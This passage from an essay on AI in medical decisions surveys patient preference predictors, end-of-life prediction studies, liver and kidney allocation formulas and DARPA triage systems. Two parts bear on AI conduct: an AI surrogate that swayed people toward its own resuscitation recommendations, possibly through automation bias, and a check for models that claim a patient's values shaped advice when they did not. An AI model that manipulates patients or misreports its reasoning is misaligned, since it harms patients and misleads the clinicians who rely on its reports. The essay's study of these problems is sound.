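Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed to meet this objection by further training an ordinary language model on the patient's own emails, health records, social media posts and questionnaire answers. Engineers could give the medical material more weight by training the model on it more often than on, say, her shopping history. Doctors could then use this "digital psychological twin" to predict what she would want. It might also predict how much she would want her family involved, and how sure she would be.

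*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reason such a system might offer. In 1990 John emailed a friend whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive like that. His family could weigh that email against everything else they knew about him. Earp and colleagues had not yet finished and tested their own system when they wrote this, but other researchers had tested related ones.

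### Recent tests

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing. They trained three models to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have on record, and the third added more about personal preferences. All three predicted the answers more accurately than the participants' partners did, and were right up to 70.6% of the time.

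In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects on health and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. With only five examples it did little better than chance, and in that experiment it stopped improving after about ten.

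In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues let 15 people in Singapore train an AI surrogate, a program running on GPT-4o that would speak for them if they could no longer make their own decisions.

1. Each participant entered the activities and goals that mattered most to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.
2. They read about an illness and decided whether they would want resuscitation.
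3. The program recommended for or against resuscitation and explained why.
4. The participant said whether they agreed and what it had missed, and the program used these comments in the next round.

The five rounds ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in conflict. Participants agreed with the program in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), the figure Sim and colleagues emphasise. But the program's recommendation matched the participant's initial choice in only 56 cases (75%). In the other nine cases of agreement, it recommended the opposite and the participant then agreed with it.

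People accepted the program's answer in nine of the 19 cases where it contradicted them about their own deaths. Its explanation may have helped them see what they really valued, or they may have deferred to a machine that seemed confident, as people do under automation bias. The difference matters because a program that persuades its owner while she is well will later seem to have predicted her wishes accurately.

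| Who or what predicted | Whose choices | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, in the 16 earlier studies | 2,595 patients | 68% |
| The 1% rule | Patients in selected scenarios | 78.5% |
| Starke and colleagues' best model | 1,811 Swiss survey participants | 70.6% |
| GPT-4, in Cheng and colleagues' test | 50 synthetic patients | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o, in Sim and colleagues' test | 15 workshop participants | 75% |

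The questions differed too much to rank the results, but apart from those for the rule's easier scenarios, they are all fairly close to 70%. People's own inconsistency may be part of the reason. In a study by Stanford and Google DeepMind researchers, language models interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and then imitated them. Earp and colleagues cite the study's figure of 85% and suggest that accuracy around that level would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. People repeated their answers about 81% of the time, and the imitations matched them about 69% of the time, which is 85% of 81%. Although those questions were mostly about social attitudes rather than treatments such as ventilators, nobody should expect a program to predict people's answers more reliably than they would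 repeat them.

The language models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may do better. Current evidence indicates that software can predict patients' stated choices about as well as their families can, which would help patients who have no family. Each is wrong about roughly three patients in ten.

Even a clearly stated wish is useful only if the software acts on it. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a good way to check this. In the study, language models advise a physician, rate from 1 to 5 how aggressive their recommended treatment is, and state whether the patient's values influenced the recommendation. A hospital could give a model the same case twice, with opposite wishes. If the model reported both times that the wishes had influenced its recommendation, but the rating stayed the same, the hospital could not rely on that report.

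### Prediction and consent

Even a perfect prediction that the woman would have agreed to have the ventilator stopped would not be consent, because she never authorised anyone to stop it.

Some critics add that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that this would hold the program to a higher standard than human surrogates. If a son correctly reports what his mother wanted, we don't ignore him just because he can't explain her reasons. This is a good reply about understanding, but it doesn't settle the question of consent. The son, unlike the program, may have authority from his mother or the law to decide, and he has to live with the result. As the medical ethicist Dan Brock told Scientific American, the fact that an algorithm is a better predictor doesn't mean we should use it.

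Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea of using a predictor but thought surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five would not use one because they chose what was best for the patient instead of trying to guess her wishes.

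A patient who wanted a predictor could authorise it while she was well. The consent objection would then be much weaker, as it was when the woman left a written threshold. For other patients, Earp and colleagues want the predictor to be optional and to inform the surrogate, who would keep the final decision. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that this arrangement may be hard to maintain. If the predictor works well, surrogates and clinicians could come to have a moral or legal duty to follow it. A son who disagreed with its prediction of his mother's wishes would then have to argue against it.

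*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states another problem in its title. If the woman wrote that she would never want to live on a machine, her family can read what she wrote. If she wrote nothing relevant, it's unclear what a model could have learned from her emails. But many people probably fall in between, with a few revealing remarks scattered through thousands of messages. A program that found those remarks and showed them to the family would be useful even if it predicted nothing. It would also be safer than one that made predictions, because relatives can't check a probability the way they can check a quotation.

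### What the predictor should predict

People sometimes choose against their own values. Earp and colleagues discuss a patient who always refused injections because he was terrified of needles. If he is unconscious and needs a drug through a drip, a program that predicts his behaviour would predict a refusal. They think it should instead identify the treatment that best fits his deeper values, and nearly everyone would agree in this case. The same principle is more dangerous in other cases, because a program that may set aside a choice that reflects fear could also set aside a refusal of chemotherapy. Somebody has to specify which fears justify setting a choice aside.

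Developers face this problem before they write any code. On a BMJ blog, researchers planning an assistant for resuscitation decisions describe finding that they didn't know what to train it to predict. It could predict the order in the patient's record, the order she would have wanted, the one she and her doctor would probably have agreed on, or whether doctors would resuscitate her. Hospitals have the most data on recorded orders and on what doctors did. A model trained on those data would learn the hospital's habits and could then present them to the family as the patient's wishes.

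### Wishes that change

Software that predicts patients' preferences relies on past information, which may no longer reflect what a patient wants. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about the end of life were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. A woman who wrote at forty that she would never accept a wheelchair may feel differently after a year in one. In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, Ahmad (2025) calls a system's presentation of old values as current ones the "frozen self" error. He recommends dating each statement and updating the system as the illness progresses.

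Earp and colleagues point out that advance directives go out of date too, and that a predictor could include messages from the patient's last few weeks, which makes it better than a form she signed fifteen years ago. It can't help once she is unconscious, because nobody knows what she would say about her current state. Relatives have the same difficulty, so this is a reason for caution about every prediction, whether it comes from relatives or software.

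### Fairness across cultures and religions

In the United States, Black patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. Ahmad uses this difference to show why common tests of fairness don't work well for these decisions. One test requires an algorithm to recommend a treatment at the same rate for every group. If the difference reflects what patients want, equal rates would override their wishes. If it reflects mistrust of hospitals or poor communication, a model that reproduces it will perpetuate the problem. It's impossible to tell from the rates alone which explanation is right.

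As with stopping a ventilator, wrongly withholding resuscitation from a patient is the worse mistake, Ahmad argues, because nobody can correct it. A developer can build this in by giving the worse mistake a greater cost. Let *p* be the probability that she would refuse resuscitation, and suppose that wrongly withholding it is ten times as bad as wrongly giving it. The expected cost of withholding is 10 × (1 − *p*), and the expected cost of resuscitating is *p*. Withholding is better only if

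*p* > 10 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 10/11, or about 91%.

A predictor that is right about 70% of the time will seldom justify 91% confidence, so it would rarely recommend withholding. The factor of ten is invented, and a family that had watched a bad resuscitation might choose two, which would lower the threshold to 67%. The choice of factor could decide whether a patient dies, and it cannot be derived from any amount of data about her.

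For some patients, "what would she have chosen?" isn't the right question. Ahmad describes Confucian traditions in which the family decides together, and Islamic ones in which life is a trust from God rather than a personal possession. He wants developers to work with local communities to adapt their systems. That is reasonable as long as developers don't build in the assumption that every patient shares the views of her tradition. A Muslim patient may disagree with her imam, for example. It would be better to ask her, while she can still answer, whether she wants her family or her religion to guide the decision.

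Ahmad noted that no hospital yet used an AI surrogate in clinical practice.

### How a formula ranks patients for a liver

When there aren't enough organs, even knowing exactly what every patient wants doesn't settle who should get one, because they all want one. Somebody has to rank the patients, and in Britain a formula does much of this for livers. Until 2018 the health service offered a donated liver to a transplant centre, whose doctors chose the patient. Since then it has offered most livers from brain-dead adult donors to named patients across the country, in order of their Transplant Benefit Score.

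The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to make two estimates. One is how many days the patient can expect to live in the next five years without a transplant, which measures need. The other is how many days she can expect to live in the same period with this particular liver. The score is the difference:

benefit = expected days with the liver − expected days without it

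Nobody can score more than about 1,826, the number of days in five years. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, although her doctors may turn it down.

In 2024 Antony Attia and colleagues examined how the formula treats age. They used the blood results and ages of 1,808 patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit, and synthetic data for the other facts. By the usual measures, the younger and older patients were equally ill, but their scores were very different. The table gives the median for each group.

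| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Expected days with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The formula predicts that older patients will die much sooner than younger ones without a transplant, and that both groups will do about equally well with one. Older patients therefore seem to gain almost twice as much. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill to score that high.

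The five-year limit is a major reason for this. Suppose a 65-year-old man would live 12 more years with a transplant and one without it, while a 30-year-old woman would live 30 more years with a transplant and five without it. The transplant would add 11 years to his life and 25 to hers. But the formula stops counting after five years, so by its count he gains four years and she gains none.

One reason for the limit is that long-term predictions are less reliable. Another is that counting every future year would put most people over 60 at the back of the queue. The scheme also achieved some of its designers' aims, as short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates became more equal across ages. Attia and colleagues doubted the predictions because the waiting-list data might be biased and the follow-up was short. Better data could fix that, but it wouldn't show whether five years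 is the right limit. Moor thought computers should never rank our basic values, and this one didn't, because people chose the limit. A patient who reads that the formula maximises "benefit" may not notice that people made this choice.

### Learning kidney priorities from the public

Instead of having experts choose the values, researchers have tried to learn them from the public. Rachel Freedman and colleagues did this for kidney exchange, in which people who can't donate to their own relatives swap donors with other families. They asked members of the public to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking and general health. A statistical model then gave each type of patient a weight, such that

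chance of choosing A over B = weight of A / (weight of A + weight of B)

If a light drinker has a weight of 1 and a heavy drinker of the same age has a weight of 0.25, the model predicts that people will choose the light drinker 80% of the time. Freedman's team used the weights only to choose between sets of swaps that would provide the same number of transplants. This is a modest use, because following the public's preferences doesn't reduce the total number of transplants.

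In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) doubted that such models capture how people decide. They interviewed 20 Americans, who explained their choices between patients aloud. Ten used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature unevenly. Someone might ignore a patient's drinking unless it was heavy, for instance, whereas a simple model counts every drink the same. Some simplified the choice by ignoring most of the facts, and some added up points. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their decisions. Thirteen thought AI might be useful for this purpose, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

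Twenty interviews can't show how often a simple model would give the wrong answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) has more encouraging figures. A small neural network trained on 20 of a person's choices predicted that person's other choices with 82% accuracy, or 76% when people could also decline to choose. Language models given the same 20 examples hardly improved. So a model can often predict a person's choice without following their reasoning.

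Keswani and colleagues think the reasoning matters as well, and in this case they are right. A model fitted to ordinary cases may go badly wrong with an unusual patient, where a person would stop and think. A patient who didn't get a kidney can also fairly ask why, and "people like you lost 82% of similar comparisons" doesn't give a reason. The four people who changed their minds are also a problem, because a survey records people's first answers. If the public is to set priorities, they should be based on the answers people give after thinking.

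A hospital that skipped the survey and asked a language model to choose would get priorities that nobody had agreed on. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that language models put equal distribution of resources above benefit to the patient. GPT-4.1 wrote the test cases and also played the experts who criticised them, although people reviewed the results. No clinicians or ethicists answered the same cases, so it is unclear whether the models' preference is a mistake, and many people would share it. The objection to using the models is that a hospital could adopt this preference without knowing, as it could the inconsistent moral verdicts described earlier.

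### Triage in disasters and on the battlefield

After a bombing, rescuers have to decide within minutes whom to treat first. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs two programmes on this problem. The Triage Challenge covers how to identify who is badly hurt, and In the Moment covers how to decide who should be treated first.

In the Triage Challenge, teams send robots and drones into a staged disaster to locate casualties and report their injuries without touching them. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes the system of Team Chiron, which came fourth of 11 teams in the first round. Separate programs examined the camera, radar and sound recordings for signs such as bleeding or closed eyes. A Bayesian network, a map of how likely each sign makes the others, then combined their results.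 Three emergency experts helped set the probabilities. For example, if camera images show that a leg is missing, the network puts the chance of severe bleeding at 80% to 95%, even if no blood is visible in the images.

The organisers used actors and mannequins as casualties, and the team reported results for 20 of them. Each needed nine assessments, for a total of 180.

| | Without the network | With the network |
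|---|---|---|
| Assessments attempted | 55 | 171 |
| Correct assessments | 25 | 96 |
| Correct, as a share of all 180 | 14% | 53% |
| Correct, as a share of those attempted | 46% | 56% |

The system improved mostly by answering more often. When it answered, it was still wrong 44% of the time. For severe bleeding, which can kill within minutes, it got 12 of 19 answers right, while random guessing would have got nine or ten. These are early results from difficult conditions, and a rough report may be better than none where no medic can go, but a medic who trusted it would pass by some people who were bleeding to death.

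DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, deals with decisions on which trusted experts disagree. Its researchers describe decision-makers by attributes, such as how much risk they accept, and try to build software that matches a chosen profile. For one project, Brian Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and moral desert (giving less priority to people who caused their own injuries). They instructed small open language models to favour or disregard each attribute, which shifted the models' choices to some extent.

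Suppose a drunk driver and the pedestrian he hit are equally badly injured, and there is only one medic. A model set to give moral desert a high weight would send the medic to the pedestrian, while a model set to give it a low weight would ignore whose fault the crash was. If this works reliably, software can apply whatever values people give it. The choice of values then matters more, because the same program would apply bad values as reliably as good ones.

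In war, the law already limits that choice. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, and it protects wounded enemies as well as a country's own soldiers. An army could easily set a model to treat its own side first, and a medic who followed that model could be breaking the law. The Convention has no rule for which of two equally urgent patients should come first, so a profile would still have to settle that. Matching the model to the medic on duty is only a good idea if that medic's values are acceptable.

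### Who may set the values

Decisions about the woman's own treatment should follow her values, within the law. If nobody can find out what they were, a prediction that is about 70% accurate is some evidence, and her surrogate may reasonably consider it. Neither the hospital nor the company that sells the software should replace her values with its own by choosing a convenient threshold.

Allocating shared resources is harder, because the people who lose out under a policy are often not the ones who chose it. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different ways of allocating organs. The Andersons would keep machines away from questions on which ethicists disagree, but each donated liver will still go to someone. If individual doctors decide, the disagreement remains, and the result depends on which doctor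 a patient has.

One reason to survey the public is that anyone might need a kidney one day. But people may also dislike drinkers or foreigners, and a model will learn that dislike along with their concern for the young. Philosophers and doctors can spot some of these prejudices, but they are not elected. In one study that Keswani and colleagues mention, kidney specialists preferred to leave the social side of allocation to policymakers.

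The best arrangement is probably a public body that has to explain its decisions. It could survey people who have considered the arguments, rule out criteria that the law forbids, and ask experts what each formula would do. It should publish the formula and its effects on different groups before anyone uses it. Britain's liver scheme meets part of this standard because its formula is public, which allowed outside researchers to calculate how it affects younger patients. Patients still need a way to challenge their own rankings, and someone with the power to change the formula has to consider those challenges.

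Reasonable people would still disagree about the result. Some would count a young patient's later decades, and others would give everyone an equal claim to the next five years. Software can show both groups how many people would live or die under each rule, and who they would be, but they would still have to vote on which rule to use.
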